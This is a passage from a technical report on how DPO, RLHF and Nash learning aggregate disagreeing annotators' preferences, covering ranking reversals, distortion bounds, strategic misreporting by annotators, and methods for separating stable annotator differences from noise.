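Shirali and colleagues call the required shifts modest, but with four options, a distance of 0.23 could mean raising one option's share from 25% to 48%. The search selects the most damaging direction, so an arbitrary shift of that size would usually do less damage. The result also implies that no choice of sampling shares would reorder the options in the other 1,213 questions. Shirali and colleagues report that the Borda and average-reward rankings agree for most questions, possibly because the parties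 often gave similar answers. But sorting people by party probably hides much disagreement, since the estimate treats all variation within a party as noise around a shared taste. The survey analysis shows that ordinary political differences can produce these reversals, but it is a poor guide to how often they happen among chatbot responses.

### Consistent annotators reveal less about strength

The ranking also depends on how noisily people choose. In the original example with three responses and uniform sampling, DPO wrongly ranks a first. Shirali and colleagues double the temperature of the choice model, replacing σ(gap) with σ(gap/2). Everyone's rewards stay the same, but annotators more often pick the response they value less. DPO now ranks b first, in agreement with the average reward.

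Noise helps here because doubling the temperature halves the gaps, which moves them off the flat part of σ. Type A prefers c to b by a gap of 3, and type B prefers b to c by a gap of 5. At the original temperature, type A chooses b 5% of the time and type B 99%, about equally far from an even split. At the doubled temperature, they choose b 18% and 92% of the time, so type B's stronger preference has more effect. As a result, b's win rate against c rises from 52% to 55%, while a's falls slightly.

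If the annotators never made a mistake, type A would always rank the responses a, c, b and type B would always rank them b, c, a. Every pair would then split evenly and all three responses would tie, so the labels would not show that type B cares more. Clearer instructions and more careful annotators reduce ordinary errors, but they can also remove the inconsistency that lets a pooled fit reflect how strong a preference is.

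### Minorities cannot make up for their numbers

In the 70/30 example above, a mild majority outvoted a minority with a much stronger preference. Shirali and colleagues give a more extreme example. Nine tenths of annotators rate response a at 0.5 and response b at 1. The remaining tenth also rate a at 0.5 but find b offensive and rate it at −10. The average reward is 0.5 for a and −0.1 for b. Annotators choose b 56% of the time, so DPO ranks it first, and at β = 0.1 with a uniform reference policy it produces b 92% of the time. The average-reward policy would produce b about once in 400 responses.

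The offended annotators could change the result only if there were more of them. They would have to make up about a fifth of all annotators for *a* to rank higher.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe how this might happen in a real product. A company builds an assistant that helps high-school students with college admissions and trains it on customer feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The model learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts those who need it. Suppose 80% of customers prefer other content by a reward gap of 1, and 20% prefer the grant information by a gap of 10. The grant information then has the higher average reward, by 1.2, but wins only 42% of comparisons.

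The example has a second problem, unrelated to DPO's loss. If the customers who give feedback are richer than the students who will use the assistant, even a perfect average of the annotators' preferences represents the wrong group.

### Annotators can gain by misreporting

The discussion so far assumes that every annotator answers honestly. Voting theorists have long known that people may get a result they prefer under Borda count by misstating their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that preference learning gives annotators the same incentive.

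In the earlier example, the 51% majority can gain by misreporting its preferences. These annotators value responses a, b and c at 10, 1 and 0, but DPO ranks b first because everyone chooses it over c. If the majority pretends to prefer c to b, b's average win rate over its two rivals drops from 74.5% to 49%, c's rises from 24.5% to 50%, and a's stays at 51%. DPO then ranks a first, and at a low β the majority gets a reward close to 10 instead of about 1.

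Annotators can change the ranking by overstating their certainty, even if they report their order of preference truthfully. In the summary-length example, type A annotators choose long over medium 95% of the time and long over short 98% of the time. If they chose long every time, long's Borda count would rise to 0.506 and overtake medium's.

How much this matters depends on who gives the feedback. In the first example, at least 92% of the majority would have to join in and know roughly how everyone else was voting. One hired annotator among thousands has little influence on the outcome and perhaps little interest in it. An organised group that supplies much of the feedback on a public chatbot is in a better position to change the outcome.

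Giving more weight to strong preferences would not remove the incentive to misreport. If a developer asked people for numerical rewards and averaged them, anyone could gain influence by exaggerating, whereas a comparison limits each annotator to one vote per label. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship as its main example of a rule that gives no reason to lie. Random dictatorship picks one person at random and follows that person's ranking, so a misreport can only hurt the person who made it. The paper also mentions the Median-of-MLEs, a learning method designed to leave labellers little to gain from manipulating noisy comparisons. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* still lists robustness to strategic manipulation among the field's unsolved problems.

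### How large the loss can get

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average utility such failures can cost in the worst case. They give each person a utility u(y) between 0 and 1 for each response, and assume that a person prefers a to b with probability

σ(k · (u(a) − u(b))).

The number k measures how consistently people choose the response they prefer. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, but this report uses β for the penalty weight.) The rewards used so far are r = k · u, so k is the largest reward gap anyone can have between two responses. If people choose the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, k is log 99, or about 4.6.

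The distortion of a training method is the ratio

(highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve) / (average utility of the policy the method learns),

taken for the population on which the method does worst. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that the method may deliver only half of what was possible. The analysis assumes unlimited data, a single prompt and an unrestricted policy. Under those conditions DPO and RLHF have the same distortion.

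Some distortion is unavoidable for every method if each annotator supplies only one comparison. Take k = 4.6 and a large number of responses, one of which is special. A minority of 10.5% values the special response at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and all the others at 0.05. These shares make every pair of responses split 50/50 in the pooled data, so no method can find the special response except by luck. Its average utility is 0.105, against 0.045 for any other. As the majority's 0.05 shrinks towards zero, with the shares adjusted to keep every pair even, the ratio approaches

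R(k) = (k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)),

which is 2.34 at k = 4.6 and close to k/2 for larger k.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, drops the assumption that a single reward function explains the comparisons. It first fits a preference model that predicts how often people choose one response over another. It then treats training as a game between two policies, where the winner is the policy whose response people prefer, and looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating. Because the game is symmetric, the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other permitted policy. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) also uses this property to characterise the method.

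From that property Gölz and colleagues get the bound in a few lines. For a utility gap d between 0 and 1, the curve σ(k·d) − 1/2 lies below its tangent at zero, (k/4)·d, and above the straight line that joins its two ends, m·d with m = σ(k) − 1/2. It follows that for any responses x and y, averaged over the population,

P(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≤ (k/4) · U(x) − m · U(y),

where U is average utility. Draw x from the Nash policy and y from the best permitted policy. The Nash policy wins at least half of these comparisons, so the left side is at least zero on average. Therefore m · U(best) ≤ (k/4) · U(Nash), and the ratio of the two utilities is at most (k/4)/m, which equals R(k). The argument uses neither the sampling shares nor the reference policy, and the guarantee holds whatever they are.

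The bounds are worse for DPO and RLHF. If nothing keeps the policy near the reference policy, both pick the response with the highest Borda count. The proof of their bound applies the inequality above twice, so their distortion is guaranteed to be at most R(k)², or 5.5 at k = 4.6. Gölz and colleagues also prove that their actual distortion exceeds R(k) and, when k is large, is at least roughly k, about twice the distortion of Nash learning.

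Once the policy has to stay near the reference policy, DPO's worst case can grow exponentially with k. The construction uses three responses, illustrated here with k = 4.6. A majority of 96% values a at 0.22, b at 0 and c at 1, while a minority of 4% values b at 1 and the others at 0. The dataset contains c 200 times as often as a or b, so the learned ranking of a and b depends almost entirely on how often each beats c. Because of the minority, b beats c 4.9% of the time, while a does so 4.6% of the time. DPO therefore ranks b above a. If the reference policy almost never produces c, and the limit on departures keeps it rare, the trained policy is left with a and b, and it produces b. The average utility of b is 0.04 and that of a is 0.21, a ratio of about five.

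If a developer chooses the two responses in a pair jointly instead of drawing them independently, the ratio has no upper limit. Gölz and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by users' pairwise votes, fits the same Bradley-Terry model and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. Its ranking could therefore depend on which models it pairs.

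The exponential bound requires a dataset very unlike what the reference policy produces. That can happen when a developer trains on comparisons of a stronger model's responses. Many developers instead sample the responses from the model they are about to train. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large DPO's distortion can be in that case.

### Worst cases and typical cases

Applied to the examples above, Nash learning corrects some of DPO's mistakes and repeats others. With the policy free to move as far as it likes, and with uniform sampling, the methods choose as follows:

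| Example | Highest average reward | DPO | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three summary lengths | short or long | medium | medium |
| Two types, responses a, b, c | b | a | b |
| The same a and b, new third response | b | a | b |
| 51% against 49% | a | b | a |
| 90% against 10% | a | b | b |

Nash learning gets the second, third and fourth cases right because in each, one response beats all the others head to head, and the equilibrium policy chooses that response however often its rivals appear in the dataset. It fails in the first and last because it too works only from win rates. It is also harder to run. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a version of it won 59.8% of comparisons against RLHF on a summarisation task, but had to solve a min-max problem where RLHF needs only a minimisation. Nash learning optimises win rate, so that result does not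 show a higher average reward.

The losses in these examples are smaller than the bounds allow. If each type's least-liked response has utility zero, the summary-length example has a ratio of 1.33, against an R(4) of 2.07, and the 90/10 example has a ratio of 2.33, against an R(k) of about 5.3. Ratios can also make a loss look larger than it is. In the population that attains the lower bound, the majority gets almost nothing from any response, so the loss from missing the special one is only 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the majority valued the ordinary responses at 0.5 instead of 0.05, and the minority were large enough to keep every pair even, the ratio would fall to 1.67 but the loss would triple to 0.18.

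Measurements on real ratings are scarce. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person for training, and measured utility with held-out ratings. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, meaning that the best single policy for that group would have given it 28% more utility. Their method, which uses known group membership to serve groups differently, reduced this to 1.08. Part of the 1.28 comes from giving everyone the same policy, so a better loss function would not remove it. Results from ratings of four coffees also may not carry over to open-ended text.

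The bounds are most useful for comparing methods. They show that DPO's guarantee depends on how the developer samples comparisons, while Nash learning's does not, and that no method given only one anonymous comparison per person can rule out a substantial loss. They do not predict the loss on a given dataset, which depends on how strongly its annotators disagree and how much of that disagreement reflects lasting differences between people.

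## Telling stable differences between annotators from noise

Labels can disagree because annotators have different stable preferences or because individual annotators choose inconsistently. They can also disagree because annotators must pick one answer even when they find both equally good, or good in ways they can't compare. Separate policies would help people whose preferences differ stably, but wouldn't help people who choose inconsistently. If people have no preference, the developer should stop forcing them to choose.

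In their ICML workshop paper *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out which kinds of label can distinguish stable differences between annotators from noise. They consider one pair of responses at a time and do not assume the Bradley-Terry model or any reward function.

### What anonymous labels determine

Imagine first that annotators may answer "a", "b" or "no preference", where the last covers ties, refusals and responses a person can't compare. For a person of type u, let n_u be the probability of answering "no preference", and let the lean m_u be the probability of answering a minus the probability of answering b. Someone who always picks a has a lean of 1, and someone who picks each half the time has a lean of 0. With q_u again the share of type u, Saravanan and colleagues define

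μ = Σ_u q_u · m_u, τ = Σ_u q_u · (m_u − μ)², α = Σ_u q_u · n_u.

The average lean μ is the net direction of preference. The variance τ is persistent disagreement, or how much leans differ between people. It doesn't include wavering, so if everyone picks a with the same probability of 60%, the labels vary but τ is zero. The share of "no preference" answers is α.

Most preference datasets let annotators choose only a or b. Saravanan and colleagues assume that a person with no preference then picks either with equal probability. These random picks cancel out on average, so a random annotator picks a with probability (1 + μ)/2. Anonymous labels with two possible values reveal only this probability, so they determine μ but not τ or α.

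The two unknowns do have limits. A person's lean can't be larger than the probability that the person has a preference at all, so |m_u| ≤ 1 − n_u. Since leans lie between −1 and 1, squaring them never makes them larger, which gives m_u² ≤ 1 − n_u as well. Averaging both inequalities over the population yields

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

Every combination within these limits is possible. If all annotators have the same lean, τ is zero. If each annotator always picks a, always picks b, or never has a preference, τ reaches its upper limit. Mixing these two populations gives every value in between.

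For the pair in the first section, 75% of labels favor a, so μ is 0.5. If everyone has a preference, τ could be anything from 0, as in the uniform population described there, to 0.75, as in the split one. The same 75% could also arise if half the annotators flip coins and the other half all prefer a.

People with no preference may tend to click the longer response rather than choose as if by a fair coin flip. If so, the labels don't even determine μ. A 60% share for a could come from 20% of people who have no preference and click a for its length, and 80% who split evenly between the two responses.

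### Asking the same person twice

Two randomly chosen people give different answers with probability (1 − μ²)/2. One person of type u, asked twice, gives different answers with probability (1 − m_u²)/2. The average of m_u² over the population is μ² + τ, so the average rate of self-contradiction is (1 − μ² − τ)/2. Subtracting this from the rate for two people leaves τ/2, so

τ = 2 · (disagreement between two people − disagreement of one person with themselves).

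Suppose two people disagree on a pair 50% of the time, and one person asked twice gives different answers 20% of the time. Persistent disagreement is then 2 · (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.6, out of a possible 1 for an evenly split pair. Two equally common types with opposite favourites would produce these rates if each person picked their favourite 89% of the time. So would a population in which 60% never change their answer, half of them on each side, and 40% answer at random. The test can't distinguish between these populations, or show whether the 40% waver or have no preference. Estimating the distribution of types requires other data.

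In the earlier example of a mild 70% majority and a strong 30% minority, two people would disagree 50% of the time and one person asked twice would change their answer 29% of the time, so τ is 0.43. The test would show a developer that annotators differ persistently, but not that DPO has ranked the wrong response first. Two equally common types, one preferring a by a gap of 1.69 and the other preferring b by 1.45, would give the same two rates, and in that population a does have the higher average reward.

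The formula also assumes that a person's two answers are independent given the person's type, which fails if people remember their first answer. If annotators in the uniform population remember and repeat their first answer half the time, they contradict themselves about 19% of the time instead of 37.5%, and the formula gives a τ of 0.375 even though there are no types. Waiting a few days, hiding the first answer and swapping the order of the responses all reduce the effect of memory. Real changes of mind lower τ instead.

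Annotators can disagree persistently without holding different values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes annotators who take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. If each applies their own reading consistently, the disagreement will persist in a repeat test even if clearer instructions would remove it.

Measuring τ for a single pair takes a lot of data. The bounds of Saravanan and colleagues require about 15,000 repeated judgments and 61,000 anonymous labels on that pair to tell with 95% confidence whether τ and α are above or below chosen cut-offs, when both are at least 0.1 away from them. These bounds are conservative, but preference datasets usually have only a few labels per pair. Estimating the average τ over many pairs takes much less data, because the formula also holds when both disagreement rates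 are averages over the same set of pairs. If those rates were 50% and 20%, a thousand independent comparisons of each kind would be enough to estimate the average τ to within about 0.08.

Saravanan and colleagues validated their results only on synthetic data generated from the populations used in their proofs. They simulated a rule that decides for each pair whether to average out noise, personalise or ask further questions. With anonymous labels alone, the rule did about as well as guessing. It chose reliably among all three actions only when it had both repeated labels and a "no preference" option. These simulations confirm the algebra but don't show that people's repeated labels are independent.

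### Ties and abstention

If annotators have a "no preference" button, α is the share who press it, and μ is the share who pick a minus the share who pick b. The button doesn't reveal τ, because someone who picks a today might pick b tomorrow. It also groups people who find the responses equal with people who can't compare them, unless the form has a separate button for each. If annotators see the pair twice, their answers also show whether the same people decline to choose both times.

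Annotators do use a tie option. In a study reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. They rated the answers "about the same" in 148 of the 821 judgments kept for analysis (18%), although the researchers had picked pairs that differed substantially.

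Developers commonly discard ties, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. This can change what DPO learns. Suppose 30% of annotators pick a, 10% pick b and 60% have no preference. If the developer drops the ties, a wins 75% of the remaining labels and DPO learns a gap of 1.10. If the developer had instead required a choice and the undecided annotators had chosen at random, a would have won 60% of the labels and the gap would have been 0.41. Dropping the ties therefore makes the learned preference more than twice as strong for the same annotators.

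Chen and colleagues replace the Bradley-Terry model in DPO with two older models, one by Rao and Kupper and one by Davidson, which assign a probability to ties. In translation and summarisation, adding tied pairs worsened the performance of ordinary DPO but not of these variants. Both models still assume one reward function for everyone, so they can account for indifference but not for hidden types of annotator.

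### What annotators disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets with several annotators per pair. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, excluding pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Agreement, measured with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

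They then read samples of diverging pairs and recorded what seemed to have caused each disagreement, often more than one thing. The most frequent causes were:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
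| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotator error. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, takes a similar view of annotator disagreement in general. But Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes in the table from the examples, and they report no repeated judgments by the same person. When two responses differ in length, annotators may disagree because some always want short answers and others always want long ones, or because everyone finds the choice hard. Lasting differences are more plausible for the 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs where annotators significantly preferred opposite responses, since a person with a strong preference should rarely reverse it.

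Annotator identifiers provide some evidence even without repeats, because they show whether a person leans the same way across many pairs. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), one annotator favoured reasoning models 70–80% of the time on most criteria, while another favoured them only 37% of the time overall. The paper calls this pattern suggestive, which seems right because it rests on two people selected from a panel.

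Ratings are harder to interpret than choices, because annotators can give different ratings and still prefer the same response. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) analyses how three annotators rated emojis that language models had chosen for various sentences. Differences between annotators accounted for 29% of the random variation, and differences in how annotators treated particular sentences for another 23%. Neither would affect a comparison between two responses to the same sentence, since an annotator who is harsh or dislikes the sentence marks both down equally. Only an annotator's taste for a particular response would matter to DPO, and the analysis can't separate that from the 33% it classes as residual noise.

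### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to detect hidden variation from ordinary comparisons, without repeats or identifiers. Their method, distributional preference learning, trains a reward model to output a range of possible rewards for each response instead of a single number. In one version the range is a normal distribution with a mean and a variance. When annotators prefer a to b, the loss is

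−log Φ((mean(a) − mean(b)) / √(var(a) + var(b))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The other version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of reward values. A response that wins about half its comparisons against both good and bad opponents gets a large variance, because no single reward would explain that record.

To summarise a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues compute

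r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within responses).

A low r² means that much of the variation in reward depends on information the model doesn't have. One test used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, in which half the labels came from people told to pick the more helpful response and half from people told to pick the less harmful one. Merging the halves makes the labelling instruction the hidden variable. The version that models reward as a normal distribution gave an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the merged data. The other version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

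So the method detected a hidden variable that the researchers knew was there. The level of r² is much weaker evidence, because the two versions give values for the helpfulness labels that differ by more than a quarter of the scale. The result is also consistent with the impossibility proof for anonymous labels. For any single pair, a large gap in means with large variances predicts the same choices as a small gap with small variances. The method extracts more information by combining many pairs and assuming that the reward distributions have a particular shape and that the two responses' rewards are drawn independently. Even then, it can't distinguish lasting differences between annotators from wavering by individual annotators, and Siththaranjan and colleagues deliberately count both as hidden context.

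The estimated variances can still be useful. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured how often reward models scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the merged data did so for 25% of the prompts. The second version of their method did so for 32% when they ranked responses by mean reward, but for only 13% when they ranked them by a pessimistic estimate, the 1st percentile of each response's reward distribution. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66%, slightly below the ordinary model's 68%. They did not train a chatbot on these rankings.

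The method did less well on ordinary disagreement between annotators. Zhang and colleagues measured how well reward models identify pairs with strongly diverging preferences, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, even when trained on every annotator's labels. The normal version of distributional preference learning scored 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2, but it predicted individual preferences with only 53% and 57% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues modified it to allow for correlated rewards and to learn from ties and the strength of each preference, which raised the detection scores to 0.62 and 0.58 and the accuracy to 66% and 68%. Detection is still weak, and the models detect disagreement regardless of its cause.

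### How consistent annotators are with themselves

Direct repeats of response comparisons are rare. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged 75 of their comparisons again three days later, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 68% of cases overall, 74% where they had first called it much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. If the other 32% were all reversals, τ for these comparisons could be at most 0.36, even if two people disagreed about them half the time. The ceiling would be higher if some participants had instead changed their answer to "about the same". The actual value can't be calculated from this study because each participant judged answers to their own queries, so there is no rate of disagreement between people to compare with. The sample is also very small.

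In PRISM, a 2024 dataset in which identifiable participants scored chatbot replies, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases where one person had scored nearly the same prompt and reply twice. In 136 of them (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They also report an average difference of 23.7 points over all 683 cases, which is hard to reconcile with that rate. For both figures to be right, the 136 inconsistent cases would have to differ by at least 58 points on average, but the 44 of them with identical text differ by an average of 35. The true rate of inconsistency may therefore be well above 20%.

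The researchers selected those 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often scores are unstable, but they show what unstable scores look like. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and then 54. Ghafouri and colleagues classed the first as the absence of any real preference and the second as a preference made up on the spot.

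Dropping inconsistent annotators can favour some views over others. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the less consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The people they removed tended to rate prompts as less harmful. Part of this tendency may be an artefact, since someone who rates nearly everything close to the maximum of 100 has little room to be inconsistent, but the filter still changes whose views count.

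Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on Anthropic's data, for which only disagreement between people is known. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that the company's researchers agreed with its annotators 63% of the time, and that 50 new participants agreed with the existing labels 56% of the time. If two people disagree on 37% of comparisons, the average τ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.74. In the same experiment, the experimenters secretly swapped some participants' choices and asked them to explain their decision, and some defended the response they had rejected. That suggests weak preferences, but it does not measure how often people would choose differently a second time.

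Apparently no one has published an estimate of how much of the disagreement in commonly used DPO datasets is stable. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that in the most widely used ones, the same person rarely judges the same output twice. Measuring stability is not difficult. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a delay and in reverse order. All the repeat ratings were within one point of the first, while two different annotators came that close on overall similarity only 78% of the time. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 already show how often different people disagree, so asking their annotators to repeat about a thousand comparisons would provide the other rate in the formula, how often annotators disagree with themselves.

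## What comparison data can reveal about hidden types

Once a developer has established that annotators differ persistently, what else they need to know depends on their goal. Training the average-reward policy requires knowing how responses rank by average reward. Correcting DPO's loss requires knowing the spread of reward gaps across types. Training a policy for each type requires knowing the whole distribution, that is, what each type wants and how common it is. Anonymous comparisons alone determine none of these, but assumptions about the form of rewards, or small additions to the data, can make it possible to recover some of them.

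### What the pairs themselves fix

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the dataset instead of a theory of how annotators choose. With unlimited records of winning and losing responses, an analyst learns the probability that one response beats the other for each prompt and each pair that the dataset compares. Pukdee and colleagues call these probabilities the conditional preference distribution. Two populations with the same pairwise probabilities produce the same anonymous data, so no method can tell them apart.

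A good fit of the Bradley-Terry model is also weak evidence that annotators agree. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the model fits exactly whenever winners and losers are independent given the prompt. A response's fitted reward is then the log of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. For example, if a developer takes every chosen response from a strong model and every rejected one from a weak model, a single reward function fits the data exactly even though no annotator has expressed a preference.

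### The average-reward ranking

In the 70/30 population, where 70% of annotators mildly prefer a and 30% strongly prefer b, 51.7% of the pooled labels favour a. A population in which everyone prefers a by a gap of 0.07 would produce the same labels. But the best policy favours a for the uniform population and b for the 70/30 population. DPO favours a in both cases. Any other method would also have to return the same answer for both, because its input is the same, so it would be wrong about at least one.

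Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that, without information about annotators, the ranking of responses by average reward is not learnable (Proposition 5.1). The result holds for any setting with at least two responses, at least two types, and a choice probability that varies continuously with the reward gap. They call a ranking learnable if some algorithm beats random guessing by a fixed margin for every possible set of type rewards. The number of labels the algorithm uses may depend on the average rewards, but not on how the types' rewards differ around those averages.

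One proof starts with any population, multiplies everyone's rewards by 10, and dilutes the population with indifferent people until the original members make up a tenth of the total. The average rewards have not changed, so the algorithm must still succeed with the same number of labels, but nine tenths of those labels are coin flips. If the average reward gap is 0.5 in favour of b, and the non-indifferent people all agree, b wins 54.9% of the labels after a tenfold dilution and 50.5% after a hundredfold one. As the dilution continues, the data become indistinguishable from coin flips. The algorithm would then have to produce every possible ranking from the same data, each with a probability better than chance, and those probabilities would add up to more than one, which is impossible.

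This proof shows less about anonymity than the proposition might suggest. In a sufficiently diluted population, a sample of fixed size would probably contain only indifferent people, so even an interviewer who could read each sampled person's rewards exactly would fail. The pair of populations with 51.7% of labels for a is a better argument against anonymous data, because a few more labels from each person would distinguish the two populations.

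Both arguments also have exceptions. If no annotator's gap exceeds 4, then a must have the higher average reward whenever it receives more than 60% of the labels. The 60% limit comes from the case where 28% of annotators prefer b by 4 and the rest prefer a by 1.54, which makes the average gap zero. If gaps can reach 10, the limit rises to 74%, and if gaps are unlimited, no share below 100% is enough. A gap of 4 means choosing the same response 98% of the time, and the few repeat judgments discussed above suggest that people are usually much less consistent than that. The impossibility therefore matters most for close pairs, although on contentious topics a small group with very firm views could still give the higher average reward to the response that a clear majority rejects.

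### The spread of rewards

The same two populations show why the comparison data cannot reveal how much the reward gap varies across people. The variance is 0 in the uniform population and 5.25 in the 70/30 one.

Proposition 5.2 of Shirali and colleagues shows that no M-estimator can consistently estimate this variance from anonymous data. M-estimators choose the parameters with the lowest average loss over the data, as almost all neural network training does. The restriction to M-estimators seems unnecessary when rewards can take any form, since no estimator can distinguish two populations that have different variances but produce identical data. Pairs of labels from the same person can distinguish them, as in the repeat test of the previous section.

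### Opposite preferences cancel

Assuming a particular form for rewards helps because it connects people's choices on one pair to their choices on others. Chidambaram and colleagues use the linear model from above, in which a person with preference vector θ prefers the first of two responses with probability σ(X · θ), where X is the difference between the responses' feature vectors. The only unknown is then the distribution of θ across the population.

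Each person gives one binary label. Let half the people have preference vector θ and the other half −θ. For any pair, a random person then prefers the first response with probability

0.5 · σ(X · θ) + 0.5 · σ(−X · θ) = 0.5,

because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). Every pair splits evenly, as it would if everyone were indifferent. The length of θ makes no difference, so the data could come from mild disagreement, bitter disagreement or none.

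Opposite preferences also cancel in unevenly divided populations. The function σ(z) − 1/2 is odd, so in pooled labels each person with vector θ offsets one with −θ on every pair. If 60% of people hold θ and 40% hold −θ, the labels are the same as if 20% held θ and 80% were indifferent. For each vector, binary labels determine only how many more people hold it than hold its opposite.

That is enough to find the average preference vector, if the dataset compares responses that differ only slightly. For small z, σ(z) is close to 1/2 + z/4, so the pooled share of labels for the first response is approximately

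1/2 + X · E[θ] / 4.

The earlier example had two equally common types, with vectors (2, −1) and (0, 1) for accuracy and length. Their average is (1, 0), but a standard fit gave (1, 0.23). On pairs that differ by 0.1 in length alone, the types' opposite preferences cancel and the labels split evenly. On pairs that differ by 0.1 in accuracy alone, the more accurate response wins 52.5% of the time, which corresponds to the correct average gap of 0.1.

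This does not contradict Proposition 5.1, which allows rewards of any form and requires one sample size to work for all populations with the same average. Under dilution, a few people have very long preference vectors, and the straight-line approximation holds only for ever smaller differences between responses. Even in the benign example, the method needs about 1,500 labels to tell 52.5% from an even split with reasonable confidence. Writers of response pairs would also have to control the features very finely.

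### How a third option breaks the tie

Now ask each person to choose the best of three responses. The usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model gives response i the probability

exp(r_i) / (exp(r_1) + exp(r_2) + exp(r_3)).

Suppose people choose among three responses that differ in one feature, with values −1, 0 and +1, and half the people have θ = 4 while the other half have θ = −4. Everyone gives the middle response a reward of 0, the response at one end 4 and the response at the other end −4. Each person therefore chooses the middle response with probability 1/(1 + e⁴ + e⁻⁴), or 1.8%, compared with 33% if everyone were indifferent. Twenty labels, one per person, would usually be enough to distinguish this group from an indifferent one, because twenty indifferent people would all avoid the middle response only about once in 3,300 attempts.

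A shared dislike of the middle response could also produce this result, for example if everyone gave the outer responses a reward of 3.3 and the middle one 0. The middle response would then lose 96% of its binary comparisons against either neighbour, whereas in the divided population it wins half of them. The linear model assumes there is no such shared dislike. Without that assumption, a developer can rule one out by collecting some binary labels on the same responses.

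A simple case shows why three options work for other populations too. Let two of the three responses be identical, and let the third differ from them by X. With z = X · θ, a person picks the third response with probability

e^z / (e^z + 2) = 1/3 + 2z/9 + z²/27 + …

The z² term has the same value for θ and −θ, so it does not cancel in the average, and the pooled share depends on the average of (X · θ)². With two options, σ(z) has no z² term or higher even power. Higher powers of z give the averages of higher powers of X · θ, known as moments, and varying X covers every direction in which preferences might vary.

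### What the identification theorem requires

The general result comes from economics, where researchers infer consumers' tastes from their choices among products. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified*, prove without assuming a particular shape for the distribution of preference vectors that it is identifiable from one choice per person, given an unlimited number of people. Chidambaram and colleagues restate the theorem, with four conditions, for language models.

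The distribution of θ must not have very heavy tails. Its moments must be finite and satisfy Carleman's condition, which limits how fast they grow so that they determine the distribution. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions meet this condition. A distribution over a finite list of types also meets it, because the vectors on the list have a maximum length. The condition is hard to check but probably the least troublesome one for language-model data.

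The features of each option must be able to vary freely in every direction around zero. Adding the same vector to all the options changes no choice, so this amounts to having sets of nearly identical responses that differ slightly in every possible combination of features. Fox and colleagues consider the requirement modest because related proofs needed product characteristics that ranged over very large values. It is harder to meet with text than with prices. A shop can change a price by a cent without changing the product, but an extra paragraph often changes a response's length, detail and tone together, and any dataset contains only a finite number of responses. Chidambaram and colleagues interpret the condition loosely, as a need for enough variation along dimensions such as helpfulness and harmfulness. That is sensible practical advice, but the theorem does not specify how much variation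 is enough.

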